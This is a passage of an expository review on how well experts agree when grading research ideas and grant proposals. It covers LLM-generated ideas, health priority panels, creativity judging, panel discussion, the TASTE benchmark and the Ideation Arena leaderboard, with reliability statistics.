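In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) gave reviewers much more to read. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, most of them PhD students, to write one idea each for $300. All the ideas were about prompting, or how to instruct a language model, and covered seven topics such as factual accuracy and safety. For each human idea, a system using Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated one on the same topic. The first author also picked 49 ideas from the system's output to form a third set, which overlapped with the second.

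Every idea followed a template with a problem, a motivation, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. The human ideas were about 900 words long and the AI ideas almost 1,200. A language model rewrote them all in the same style, and in a small check, experts could not tell the human ideas from the AI ones. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews, scoring each idea from 1 to 10 for novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality. A review took 32 minutes on average.

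The AI ideas scored higher for novelty, at 5.64 against 4.84, while their overall scores were about the same. Averages over more than a hundred reviews can reveal such a difference even when individual reviews are unreliable. (In a follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had researchers carry out ideas of both kinds, and the human ones then came out ahead on many measures.)

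To measure reviewer agreement, Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other half's scores also separated them. Those scores did so with 56.1% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For comparison, the researchers cite 66.0% for the NeurIPS 2021 experiment and calculate 71.9% for 1,200 submissions to ICLR 2024. They conclude that reviewers probably agree less about ideas because there are no results to see.

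The comparison with NeurIPS does not support this very well. In that experiment, the second committee accepted 49% of the papers that the first had accepted and rejected 85% of those that the first had rejected. These figures average 67%, so the 66.0% apparently describes whole committees' decisions on all the papers. Separating the best quarter of ideas from the worst should be easier than deciding on every paper. But the committees had several reviewers per paper and discussed their decisions, while half of an idea's reviewers usually meant one person.

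The ICLR figure comes from the same calculation as the ideas figure, but with more reviewers in each half. If scores follow a bell curve, 71.9% accuracy implies a correlation of about 0.42 between the halves. With three or four reviewers per paper, a single reviewer would have a reliability of roughly 0.27 to 0.34, which agrees with the other estimates for conferences. For the ideas, 56.1% implies a correlation of only about 0.12. So reviewers agreed less about the ideas, though the gap is smaller than it looks from the raw percentages. The gap is also uncertain, because the top and bottom quarters contained only about 65 ideas, and sampling error could easily move the result by six percentage points.

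The ideas may also have been too similar in quality for reviewers to tell apart. Of the 49 human authors, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. Few people would have given away their best idea for $300. The AI system generated 4,000 ideas per topic, most of them near-duplicates, and submitted only those it ranked highest. Very good and very bad ideas were therefore probably rare, which makes grades less reliable, as happened when experts graded only strong grant applications.

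### The same reviews, analysed again

Two papers from 2026 reuse the reviews of 98 of these ideas, 49 human and 49 AI, to test automated judges of novelty. In *Navigating Ideation Space*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared the novelty scores that pairs of reviewers gave the same idea. The scores were identical 19.6% of the time, within one point of each other 49.1% of the time, and 1.80 points apart on average.

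Individual novelty scores had a standard deviation of about 1.8. As a baseline for these figures, two people drawing scores at random from a bell curve that wide would match about 16% of the time, come within one point 44% of the time, and differ by about 2.05 points on average. The real reviewers did only slightly better. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.236 with the scores treated as ranks and 0.258 with them treated as numbers.

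Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, instead split each idea's reviewers into two groups 2,000 times and averaged the correlation between the groups' scores. The average for novelty was 0.262. Since 67 of the 98 ideas had only two reviews, this is close to the reliability of a single reviewer, and it agrees well with the alphas. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.415 for the combined score of all an idea's reviewers. Its 95% interval is 0.113 to 0.605, so 228 reviews were too few to tell whether the panel's novelty scores were nearly useless or fairly reliable.

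| | Correlation between halves | Adjusted to the full panel | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0.262 | 0.415 | 0.113 to 0.605 |
| Feasibility | 0.123 | 0.219 | −0.172 to 0.472 |

Reviewers agreed less about feasibility than about novelty, which is surprising because whether a student could run an experiment in a few months sounds more like a matter of fact than whether an idea is new. But the topics and template had already limited the ideas to small prompting projects that a few people could carry out, so the ideas may have differed little in feasibility. Some of the agreement about novelty also comes from reviewers noticing a general difference between sources, since the AI ideas scored almost a point higher on average. Among ideas from one source, a single reviewer's reliability for novelty would be closer to 0.22. The interval for feasibility is so wide that the difference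 in agreement could also be chance.

Liu and colleagues' automated method had a correlation of 0.37 with the experts' average novelty scores. They conclude that this is close to the upper limit, but they make the familiar mistake of using the experts' low agreement with one another as that limit. With the reliability of 0.415 from Yu and colleagues, the limit is √0.415, or 0.64, and the method would be well below it. At the bottom of the reliability's interval, however, the limit would be only 0.34.

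### Health research priorities

Health research panels have used the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method to grade questions and ideas for almost two decades. According to *Ideometrics*, the organizers first choose a few criteria, such as whether a study could answer the question and whether the answer could reduce disease. Dozens of experts then propose ideas, and the organizers merge duplicates. The experts score every idea on every criterion, and the ideas are ranked by average score.

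Critics of these rankings often object that different experts would have produced a different list, according to *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, tested this with data from an exercise on newborn health in which 91 experts had judged 205 research ideas on five criteria. The experts answered "yes" (1), "no" (0) or "undecided" (0.5), or left a blank if they didn't know enough. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples of these experts and compared each sample's ranking with the full panel's.

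The top 20 ideas from a sample of 15 experts typically included 12 of the full panel's top 20, compared with two expected by chance. With 55 experts the overlap was 15, and larger samples barely improved it. Across all 205 ideas, the rank correlation with the full panel reached 0.95 at 45 experts. Later users of the method cite this result as a rule of thumb. For example, *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness* presents its panel of 42 as large enough for a stable ranking.

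Most of the difference between this correlation of 0.95 and the 0.26 for novelty scores comes from the number of experts. A correlation of 0.95 for samples of 45 implies that a single expert's reliability was only about 0.16, or somewhat more if many answers were blank. One of these experts was therefore no better a guide to the panel's opinion than a typical grant reviewer is to the opinions of other reviewers. The 0.95 also slightly overstates agreement, because Yoshida and colleagues compared each sample with the panel it came from. Two separate panels of 45 similar experts would correlate at about 0.90 and share about 14 of their top 20 ideas.

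The experts' priorities differed by country and profession, though. The 53 experts from high-income countries and the 38 from low- and middle-income countries shared only eight of their top 20 ideas, while random groups of those sizes should have shared 13 or 14. The 61 researchers and the 30 other participants, who included policy makers and doctors, shared ten, also fewer than expected. The experts from poorer countries gave higher scores in general, especially for an idea's possible impact and its effect on equity, but general optimism would not have changed the order of the ideas.

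A large panel thus gives a stable ranking only of its own members' opinions. Another 50 experts from rich countries would have made the rich countries' list more stable without bringing it closer to the other list. Once a benchmark's panel has a few dozen members, the choice of experts can matter more than their number.

Recent CHNRI exercises also report an agreement score for each idea, which is 1 if all the experts give the same answer and 0.5 if they split evenly between two answers. In *WHO global research priorities for traditional, complementary, and integrative (TCI) medicine*, 34 experts scored 157 ideas, and the median agreement was 0.474, slightly worse than an even split. Agreement was higher for the ideas at the top of the ranking. This is mostly arithmetic, because an idea can reach an average of 0.9 only if almost everybody answers "yes", so it doesn't really contradict the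 conference experiments, where committees agreed least about the best papers. The lowest average was 0.408, so the experts did not unanimously reject any idea, and they were divided on the ideas near the bottom. High agreement about the top-ranked ideas doesn't mean that a second panel would choose the same ones.

### Judging creativity

Psychologists who study creativity report far higher agreement among judges than anyone has found for research proposals. Their usual tool is the consensual assessment technique, which *Random Forest Predicts Human Ratings of Creative Stories* calls a "gold standard". *A Decision Tree Based Methodology for Evaluating Creativity in Engineering Design* summarizes the rules from its inventor, Teresa Amabile. The judges should know the field, work independently and see the products in random order. They should also compare the products with one another, for example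 a student's collage with other students' collages, instead of with an outside standard such as a Matisse.

In *Controlling stimulus ambiguity reduces spurious creative ideation variance*, four judges rated the originality of people's ideas for unusual uses of everyday objects, with an intraclass correlation of 0.93. In *The Effect of Sadness on Visual Artistic Creativity in Non-Artists*, three psychology students who rated the creativity of drawings reached 0.92.

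Both figures describe the average of all the judges. For a single judge they fall to about 0.77 and 0.79, still more than twice the reliability of most reviewers. The scoring explains part of the remaining gap. The judges of unusual uses rated ideas on a scale from common to rare, and an idea's rarity is closer to a matter of fact than its promise. Their coefficient also did not count differences in leniency. The students who rated drawings had 20 hours of training and practised on examples. The quality of what they judged probably varied more, too. Ordinary people's ideas for using a brick can range from building a wall to something no one has thought of, whereas authors and editors have usually discarded the worst research questions before an expert sees them.

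The technique can also fail badly. In *Relationships among creativity indices*, five experts in haiku and language rated poems by undergraduates. The reliability of the five experts' average was below 0.20, so a single expert's was below 0.05. The researchers dropped the haiku ratings from their analysis. If some other teams drop unreliable ratings without reporting it, the published figures will overstate how consistent judges of creativity are.

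These judges were also rating solutions to tasks a psychologist had already chosen, such as listing uses for a brick, completing a drawing exercise or writing a poem on a set theme. Creativity researchers call coming up with the task itself "problem finding." High agreement about uses for a brick is only weak evidence that experts would agree when rating the problems people come up with.

### The figures side by side

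The table lists these studies alongside studies of grants and conferences. Its last column gives the reliability of a single grader where the data allow an estimate, although some values are rough conversions.

On this measure, agreement does not fall sharply when the results are hidden. A single expert's reliability was about 0.31 for management pitches, 0.26 for the novelty of computer science ideas and 0.16 for health research ideas, and most estimates for grant reviewers lie in the same range. Conference reviewers are slightly more reliable overall. The management figure may be high because half the pitches came from famous journals and half from minor ones, which widens the range of quality.

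| Object graded | Graders | Scale | Statistic and value | Reliability of one grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management research questions (Gong and colleagues) | 48 editors and board members | Four grades | Fleiss' kappa 0.047; ordinal alpha 0.307 | 0.31 |
| The same questions (Gong and colleagues) | 174 junior researchers | Four grades | Fleiss' kappa 0.032 | – |
| Computer science ideas (Si and colleagues) | 79 researchers | 1 to 10 | Top and bottom quarters separated with 56.1% accuracy | 0.12 |
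| Novelty of 98 of those ideas (Yu and colleagues; Liu and colleagues) | The same researchers | 1 to 10 | Split-half correlation 0.262; ordinal alpha 0.236 | 0.24–0.26 |
| Feasibility of the same 98 ideas (Yu and colleagues) | The same researchers | 1 to 10 | Split-half correlation 0.123 | 0.12 |
| Research ideas in pairs (*Ideation Arena*) | Experts | Better of two | Agreement rate 56.8%; alpha about 0.60 | – |
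| Health research ideas (Yoshida and colleagues) | 91 experts | Yes, no or undecided on five criteria | Rank correlation 0.95 between 45 experts and all 91 | 0.16 or more |
| US science proposals (Cole, Cole and Simon) | About 4 per proposal | Numerical rating | About 25% of decisions reversed; kappa 0.50 | 0.18–0.37 |
| Australian proposals (Jayasinghe and colleagues) | About 4 per proposal | Numerical rating | Reliability of the average 0.44–0.53 | 0.15–0.21 |
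| Austrian proposals (Mutz and colleagues) | 2.8 per proposal | Numerical rating | Reliability of the average 0.50 | 0.26 |
| British social science proposals (Jerrim and de Vries) | 3.6 per proposal | Numerical rating | Correlation between reviewers about 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Norwegian proposals (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 3.5–4.7 per proposal | Numerical rating | Reliability of the average 0.50–0.65 | 0.18–0.29 |
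| US medical and biological proposals (Erosheva and colleagues) | 3 per proposal | Numerical rating | Reliability of the average 0.61 and 0.64 | 0.34 and 0.37 |
| 25 strong cancer proposals (Pier and colleagues) | 43 reviewers | 1 to 9 | Reliability 0 (interval 0 to 0.14) | 0 |
| NeurIPS 2014 papers (Cortes and Lawrence) | Two committees | Scores, then accept or reject | Kappa 0.33; correlation of average scores 0.55 | 0.29 |
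| NeurIPS 2021 papers (Beygelzimer and colleagues) | Two committees | Scores, then accept or reject | Kappa 0.34; correlation of average scores 0.59 | 0.26–0.32 |
| Algorithms papers (Bast) | Two committees of 12 | Accept or reject | Kappa 0.54 | – |
| Papers at 46 conferences (*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*) | Conference reviewers | Order of two papers | Same order 61.0% of the time | 0.34 |
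| Unusual uses for objects (*Controlling stimulus ambiguity reduces spurious creative ideation variance*) | 4 judges | 0 to 4 | Intraclass correlation of the average 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Drawings by non-artists (*The Effect of Sadness on Visual Artistic Creativity in Non-Artists*) | 3 trained students | 0 to 4 | Intraclass correlation of the average 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Haiku by undergraduates (*Relationships among creativity indices*) | 5 experts | 1 to 5 | Intraclass correlation of the average below 0.20 | Below 0.05 |

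## Raising agreement: more graders, discussion and clearer cases

One expert's grade for a research idea or a grant proposal usually has a reliability between 0.1 and 0.4. Funders and benchmark builders can hire more graders, let them confer, give them better instructions, or keep only the items an expert feels sure about. Any of these can raise a published agreement figure, but not all of them make the grades a better guide to quality.

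### More graders

The Spearman–Brown formula, turned around, gives the number of graders k whose average reaches a target reliability R when a single grade has reliability r:

$$k = \frac{R}{1-R} \times \frac{1-r}{r}$$

| Reliability of one grade | Graders to reach 0.5 | To reach 0.7 | To reach 0.8 | To reach 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 12 | 27 | 46 | 104 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 21 |
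| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

The top row comes from the experiment in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals again. In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had about 26 reviews of each proposal, far more than any funder collects. They estimate that a reliability of 0.5 would require 12 reviewers, four times the usual number at the NIH. Even then, the average scores of two separate panels of 12 would correlate at only 0.5.

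The number of reviewers needed depends on what they are scoring. Forscher and colleagues needed 17 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5 on a proposal's significance, the NIH criterion closest to whether a research question is worth asking. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, where three of them reached 0.35, which implies that about six would reach 0.5. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers were counting publications and past grants, which would produce agreement whether or not those counts predict good research. The reviewers' written comments had almost nothing in common. Even for counts of the kinds of words they used, such as praise or criticism, a reliability of 0.5 would have taken at least 86 reviewers per proposal.

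Adding graders soon takes a lot of expert time. The computer scientists who graded ideas for Si and colleagues spent 32 minutes on each review, and their novelty scores had a reliability of about 0.26. Twelve reviewers per idea would raise that to 0.8, but grading a benchmark of 100 ideas would then take 640 hours. The extra reviews would not remove any bias that the experts share.

### Letting the graders talk

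Discussion looks like an easier way to raise agreement than adding graders. In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) filmed the four panels in the Wisconsin experiment with 25 cancer applications. Each panel had eight to twelve reviewers, three of whom read each application and scored it alone. The panel then discussed the better-scoring half of its applications for about 15 minutes each. After each discussion, the three reviewers announced their final scores and the other members entered theirs privately.

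Agreement within the panels rose sharply. Among the three assigned reviewers, alpha averaged 0.09 before the discussion and 0.55 after it, or 0.67 with the other members' scores included. (Carnes and Pier report a starting alpha of 0.08, which pools the reviewers from all four panels.) Some of this rise comes from NIH's rules, under which panel members are supposed to score within the range the assigned reviewers have just announced or tell the room that they are departing from it.

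Agreement between the panels did not rise after discussion. The alpha for the panels' average scores was 0.23 before discussion, almost exactly what the Spearman–Brown formula predicts for averages of three such reviewers. Afterward it was 0.10 for the assigned reviewers and −0.05 for whole panels.

These figures suggest that the panels disagreed about the discussed applications both before and after discussion, but they don't show that discussion drove the panels apart. The 0.23 covers all 25 applications, while the later figures cover only those that a panel discussed, which were more alike in quality. For the discussed applications alone, Pier and colleagues report in a footnote that alpha was already −0.01 before discussion. They also found that the typical gap between the highest and lowest panel scores widened from 0.7 to 1.3 points on the nine-point scale. But two panels discussed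 the same application only if both had given it good preliminary scores, which kept the first gap small.

In one panel, for example, the three reviewers all announced a 4 after discussing an application. The chair remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that "four is a very high score" (at the NIH, lower scores are better). One reviewer switched to a 5, and the other two followed at once. The three agreed both before and after the remark, so their agreement didn't show which score was right. A second panel, whose preliminary scores for the same application also averaged 3.0, stayed at 3.

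Reliability estimates assume that graders make their errors independently, which is no longer true once they discuss their scores. Suppose three reviewers with a reliability of 0.2 each talk until they all adopt their average score. Their alpha is now 1, but if another trio did the same, the two trios' scores would correlate at only 0.43, the same as if each trio's scores had been averaged without discussion. If each trio instead adopted the opinion of its most forceful member, alpha would again be 1, but the correlation between trios would be only 0.2. Discussion improves on simple averaging only when it brings out something useful, such as a control group that two of the three had overlooked. A benchmark builder who put the within-panel figure of 0.67 into the ceiling formula would get 0.82, although the evidence from the other panels suggests a ceiling close to zero for these applications.

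At another funder, the Academy of Finland, two panels reviewed the same 65 applications in an experiment cited by Pier and colleagues, and discussion did not make the scores more reliable. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* concludes from earlier studies that discussion brings panel members closer to agreement without improving the reliability of the final score. Discussion may also change few funding decisions. According to studies cited in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, it moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

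### Rubrics, anchors and comparisons

The NIH attaches one adjective to each point on its scale and leaves reviewers to decide how "outstanding" differs from "excellent". A rubric spells out what each grade requires, and an anchor is an example of work at that grade. Pier and colleagues suggest that every panel in a specialty could score the same few standard applications and judge the rest against them, though they did not test this. Training is another approach, and *Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a brief programme in which Sattler and colleagues taught grant reviewers the rating scale to make their scores more reliable.

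All these measures help graders to use numbers in the same way. Forscher and colleagues estimated that ranking proposals by significance with a reliability of 0.5 takes 17 reviewers, and that equally reliable absolute scores take 21, because some reviewers are harsher than others. Training that made all reviewers equally harsh would therefore reduce the number needed by only about four. In the Norwegian data, too, correcting for harshness barely reduced disagreement. Rubrics could achieve more if they also changed what reviewers look for, but a rubric that directs attention to whatever is easy to check may raise agreement without improving judgments of quality, as counting an investigator's publications could.

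In comparative judgement, experts choose the better of two proposals instead of scoring each one, and a statistical model combines their choices into a ranking. This removes differences in harshness between graders, but the 17 and 21 reviewers suggest that those differences are a small part of the problem. The method might also help if choosing is easier than scoring, though there is little sign of that for research ideas. If quality and error follow bell curves, the 56.8% agreement in *Ideation Arena* corresponds to a reliability of about 0.21, no better than experts achieve with ordinary scores. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, reaching 1,225 for 50 proposals.

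### Keeping the clear cases

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton made the most thorough attempt to get experts to agree about research proposals. They built a benchmark that tests whether AI models can tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. They used a rubric, anchors and discussion to raise agreement, and then discarded most of the judgements.

The team began with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to a four-month fellowship at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team wrote some more questions. For each question, the model drafted 80 new proposals and an automated grader cut them to 20. An AI agent, with some human feedback, then chose three varied proposals that resembled the human-written ones, using resemblance as a rough measure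 of quality. This left 135 proposals, each a page or less, for 45 questions. The selection must have removed many of the worst drafts, so the remaining proposals were probably harder to tell apart.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience graded the proposals, with four grading each question. Their rubric described a 1 as typical language-model output, a 3 as something a research trainee might pitch over lunch, and a 5 as the work of a full-time researcher. It included a full example of a proposal that deserved a 5 and an instruction to ignore details that would be easy to fix. Each researcher first scored each question's three proposals alone and rated their confidence for that question as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements for about 12 minutes per question, and each researcher revised their own scores.

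Because the two pairs worked separately, Baig and colleagues could compare a researcher's preference with those of two people who had not taken part in the conversation. This measured agreement between groups, which had not improved in the Wisconsin panels.

| Preferences kept | Comparisons | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 328 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 285 | 49% |
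| Strong confidence, before discussion | 70 | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 58 | 68% |
| Same, with scores at least two points apart | 18 | 83% |
| Same, but for proposals answering different questions | 135 | 79% |
| Final benchmark | 85 | 77% |

Researchers working alone agreed barely more often than chance, despite the anchors. Everyone used the rubric, so agreement might have been even lower without it, but detailed instructions were clearly not enough. Nearly three-quarters of all scores were a 2 or a 3.

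Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which slipped from 53% to 49% over all preferences. Baig and colleagues credit the combination of discussion and strong confidence, noting that averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement, compared with 68% after a conversation. With so few comparisons, gaps of about ten points could easily be chance. The gain is harder to dismiss as chance when the scores were at least two points apart. Among these preferences, when confidence was strong, agreement rose after discussion from 46% to 83% for proposals on the same question and from 59% to 79% for proposals on different ones. For preferences held with weak or medium confidence, agreement on same-question proposals fell slightly. Perhaps the conversations mainly taught researchers which of their opinions deserved confidence. If so, a builder who pays for discussion may see no benefit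 without also recording confidence.

### Why the researchers disagreed

The team recorded the conversations. A language model then summarized the transcripts, proposed a set of causes and assigned each of 129 disagreements to one of them, so the percentages are approximate.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique will work in new settings | 23% |
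| Different weight given to importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| Other reasons | 19% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |

Misreadings, confusing text, unknown earlier work and uncertainty about the question make up 37% of the cases. A conversation can settle many of these, as could clearer writing or a literature search before grading. The two largest causes account for 44% and are harder to resolve. One is disagreement about how a technique will behave, which lasts until somebody runs the experiment. The other is disagreement about how much novelty is worth, which no experiment will settle. In one conversation, a researcher favoured a proposal for a simple first step that she thought nobody had taken,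 while her partner found it unoriginal and preferred another proposal. Both kept their original ranking after talking, although she now rated the two proposals about equal.

Baig and colleagues recommend that future graders stick to narrower areas of expertise. Graders should then miss earlier work less often. This may not reduce other disagreements much, since the Norwegian specialists disagreed with one another more than general panel members did.

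### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher, after discussion, had strong confidence about both and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the gold label. The two proposals could answer different questions, which greatly increased the number of possible pairs. In total, 166 pairs met the criteria. One proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team capped each proposal at ten appearances, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Researchers in the other discussion pair agreed with the gold labels an estimated 77% of the time.

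Four researchers each compared three pairs of proposals on each of 45 questions, making 540 judgements. Only 18 of these 135 pairs passed the filters. The other 74 of the 92 final pairs combine proposals from different questions. At the scheduled pace, the grading and discussion took about 90 hours, or roughly one hour of expert time per final pair.

These filters keep the easy pairs, which is sensible for a test because toss-ups can't distinguish a good judge from a bad one. But the 77% figure therefore applies only to pairs where a confident researcher saw a wide gap. For two of the proposals picked at random, 53% is the better guide. Doing well on TASTE would show that a model can separate strong proposals from weak ones, but not that it can make the close choices that take up most of a funding panel's time.

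Three researchers also supplied 79 of the 92 gold labels, and one of them supplied 38. They supplied so many because they felt sure and used the ends of the scale, neither of which makes someone a better judge. For the researcher with 38 labels, strong confidence and discussion raised agreement with colleagues only from 59% to 62%. Agreement rose for all seven researchers with enough data, but the other six each had only two to eight comparisons left after filtering.

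The 77% is partly simulated. When two proposals answered different questions, often nobody in the other discussion pairs had scored both. In those cases, Baig and colleagues drew one outside researcher's score for each proposal and treated the higher-scoring one as preferred. If a harsh grader scored the better proposal, the simulated preference could be wrong, so the team thinks the method slightly underestimates agreement. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. Both figures exclude ties. Counting the seven tied pairs as half right would lower the 77% to about 75%.

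Sampling error is larger than any of these corrections. The 95% interval would run from about 68% to 86% if the 85 comparisons were independent, but they are not, because four proposals appear ten times each. Agreement is about 70% on the 52 pairs that include none of those four. The result also depends on the rule for choosing which pairs to cut. When the team made the later cuts at random, agreement ranged from 70% to 82%.

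A second batch of data suggests that the method may not transfer easily. Baig and colleagues collected judgements from only four of the ten researchers on 24 more questions, with proposals seeded from published papers. Agreement was much lower, which they took as a sign of poor quality, so they left the batch out of the benchmark. They may be right about the quality, but selecting data by agreement raises the published figure, so a team that repeated the whole procedure should probably expect less than 77%.

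### The ceiling above 77%

The paper marks 77% as "expert human performance", which reasonably describes how often another researcher matches the gold labels, but a model could score higher. With 77% agreement, the pairwise formula gives a ceiling between 77% and 87%, depending on how much the pairs vary in difficulty. With the 83% agreement on the 50 fully scored pairs, the upper figure would be 91%.

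Even that may be too low, because the formula treats the gold labels and the outside scores as equally accurate. The gold labels passed a confidence filter and a score filter, and the outside scores passed neither. Suppose that the outside researchers prefer the better proposal 80% of the time. For them to match the gold labels on 77% of pairs, the gold labels must be right 95% of the time, since

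$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.77$$

A perfect judge would then score 95%, assuming that the two sides make their mistakes independently. The ten researchers came from two neighbouring communities, a training programme and a research centre, so they may share some preferences that other researchers would reject. In that case, a judge with better taste than theirs would score below the formula's figure.

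### How the models scored

No model came close to any of these ceilings. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of pairs. Kimi K3 reached 59%, Grok 4.5 reached 58%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. The average was 52%. Newer models were not consistently better. Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, scored 56%, while Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from July 2026, scored 51% and 48%. If 19 people had tossed coins for the 92 pairs, the highest score would also have been about 60% on average, so the top scores are weak evidence that any of the models has research judgement.

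Some other evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as the researchers allowed it more reasoning. When given the questions behind the proposals, it picked the preferred proposal in 69% of pairs that answered different questions, but in only 31% of the 18 pairs that answered the same one. Sixteen of the 19 models scored below 50% on those 18 pairs. They tended to favor the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the rubric called for judging the idea itself. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 points.

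The models' preferences also seem to reflect different criteria from the researchers'. When Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, the answers correlated at 0.56 to 0.83 with the models' own preferences, but at only 0.07 to 0.23 with the gold labels. The gold labels went more often to proposals that the models rated as novel and hard to carry out. The models may judge importance poorly, or the few people who supplied most of the labels may particularly like novelty. The benchmark would need labels from other researchers to distinguish between these explanations.

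Comparing 60% with 77% is also somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers had discussed the proposals with a colleague before giving their final scores, while each model worked alone. On the 52 pairs without the four most frequent proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

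## Ranking models and checking automated graders with noisy labels

Even when grades are too noisy to tell which of two proposals is better, they can still be used to tell which of two AI systems writes better proposals. Systems are ranked by their average grades over many proposals, and averaging cancels out much of the graders' error.

### Averaging over proposals

Suppose that several AI systems each write many proposals, and a different expert grades each one. Differences between the systems account for 5% of the variance in the grades, differences in quality between proposals by the same system for 15%, and error for the other 80%. The reliability of a single grade, or item-level reliability, is then 0.20, which is typical of expert graders. The system-level reliability, for each system's average over n proposals, is

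$$R = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95/n}$$

This comes to 0.34 for ten proposals per system, 0.84 for 100 and 0.96 for 500.

Averaging removes only the errors that vary from one proposal to the next. If the experts all like polished prose, the systems that produce more of it will rank too high however many proposals the experts read. A small panel has a similar problem. If one person grades everything and prefers theoretical work, her preference favours the same systems every time.

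### The Ideation Arena leaderboard

*Ideation Arena* ranks 14 language models and five agent designs, which are programs that take a model through several steps of drafting and criticism. Each design ran on two different models, making 24 systems in all. Each system received only the titles and abstracts of the works cited by a published paper, and had to propose new research from them. Experts then compared two anonymous proposals for the same task and chose the one they would rather invest time and resources in, or answered "tie" or "both bad". In total, 105 computer science researchers cast more than 6,000 votes.

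With 24 systems there are 276 possible pairings, which leaves only about 23 votes for each. The Bradley–Terry model combines them all by giving each system i a rating s_i and assuming that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The predicted odds depend only on the difference between two ratings. If the odds are 3 to 1 that A beats B and 3 to 1 that B beats C, the model predicts odds of 9 to 1 that A beats C, even if nobody has compared A with C. The ratings are the values that make the actual votes most probable. With these values, each system's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Leaderboards usually convert the ratings to the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

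GPT-5.1 came first with 1,294 points, and MOOSE-Chem, an agent running on GPT-4o, came last with 675. The average was 1,000. To test whether the order depended on who voted, the researchers recalculated it 200 times, each time using a random half of the experts. The rank correlation with the full leaderboard averaged 0.98. This slightly overstates the stability, because the full leaderboard includes the votes from each half. Two separate halves would correlate at about 0.92. The ranking is still very stable for a panel in which two experts agreed on only 56.8% of pairs.

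The ranking is stable partly because the systems differ so much. The order of systems with similar scores is far less certain. GPT-5.1 leads the runner-up, the AI-Researcher agent running on DeepSeek V3.2, by 17 points, which corresponds to winning 52.5% of their direct comparisons. Confirming a lead that small would take more than 3,000 such comparisons.

The experts' shared preferences are a bigger concern than which experts voted. When two systems were within 100 points of each other, the longer proposal won 55.8% of the time. After an adjustment for length, the ranking's correlation with the original was only 0.84, and the correlation for a separate specificity ranking was 0.75. Adjusting for length therefore changes the leaderboard more than replacing half of the experts would. The adjusted ranking is not necessarily better, because longer proposals may deserve to win if they contain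 a more careful plan, and the votes don't separate a preference for the plan from a preference for length.

### Ties, and an alpha that doesn't fit

The Bradley–Terry model does not account for ties. *Ideation Arena* uses a common solution, counting each tie as half a win for both systems. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two alternatives, the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models, which give ties a separate probability that rises as the two ratings get closer. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) explains that in a typical arena a draw moves the two ratings toward each other. That makes sense if a draw means that the systems are equally good, but "both bad" is also a judgment of their absolute quality. Because "both bad" was rare here, the ranking barely changed when the researchers counted it as a loss for both proposals against an imaginary acceptable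 one.

Ties matter for checking the panel's agreement. *Ideation Arena* reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 and 56.8% agreement on overall quality, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. Ties made up 10.6% of the verdicts and wins for either side about 45% each. If a loss is scored as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1, two votes drawn at random would have an average squared distance of 0.447. An alpha of 0.61 would require an average squared distance of 0.175 between experts' votes on the same comparison.

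But the experts disagreed on 43.2% of pairs. Ties can explain at most 21.2 points of this, and only if no two experts ever called the same pair a tie. Each clash between a tie and a win adds 0.25 to the total. The other 22 points must be opposite verdicts, which add 1 each. The average squared distance is therefore at least

$$0.212 \times 0.25 + 0.220 \times 1 = 0.273$$

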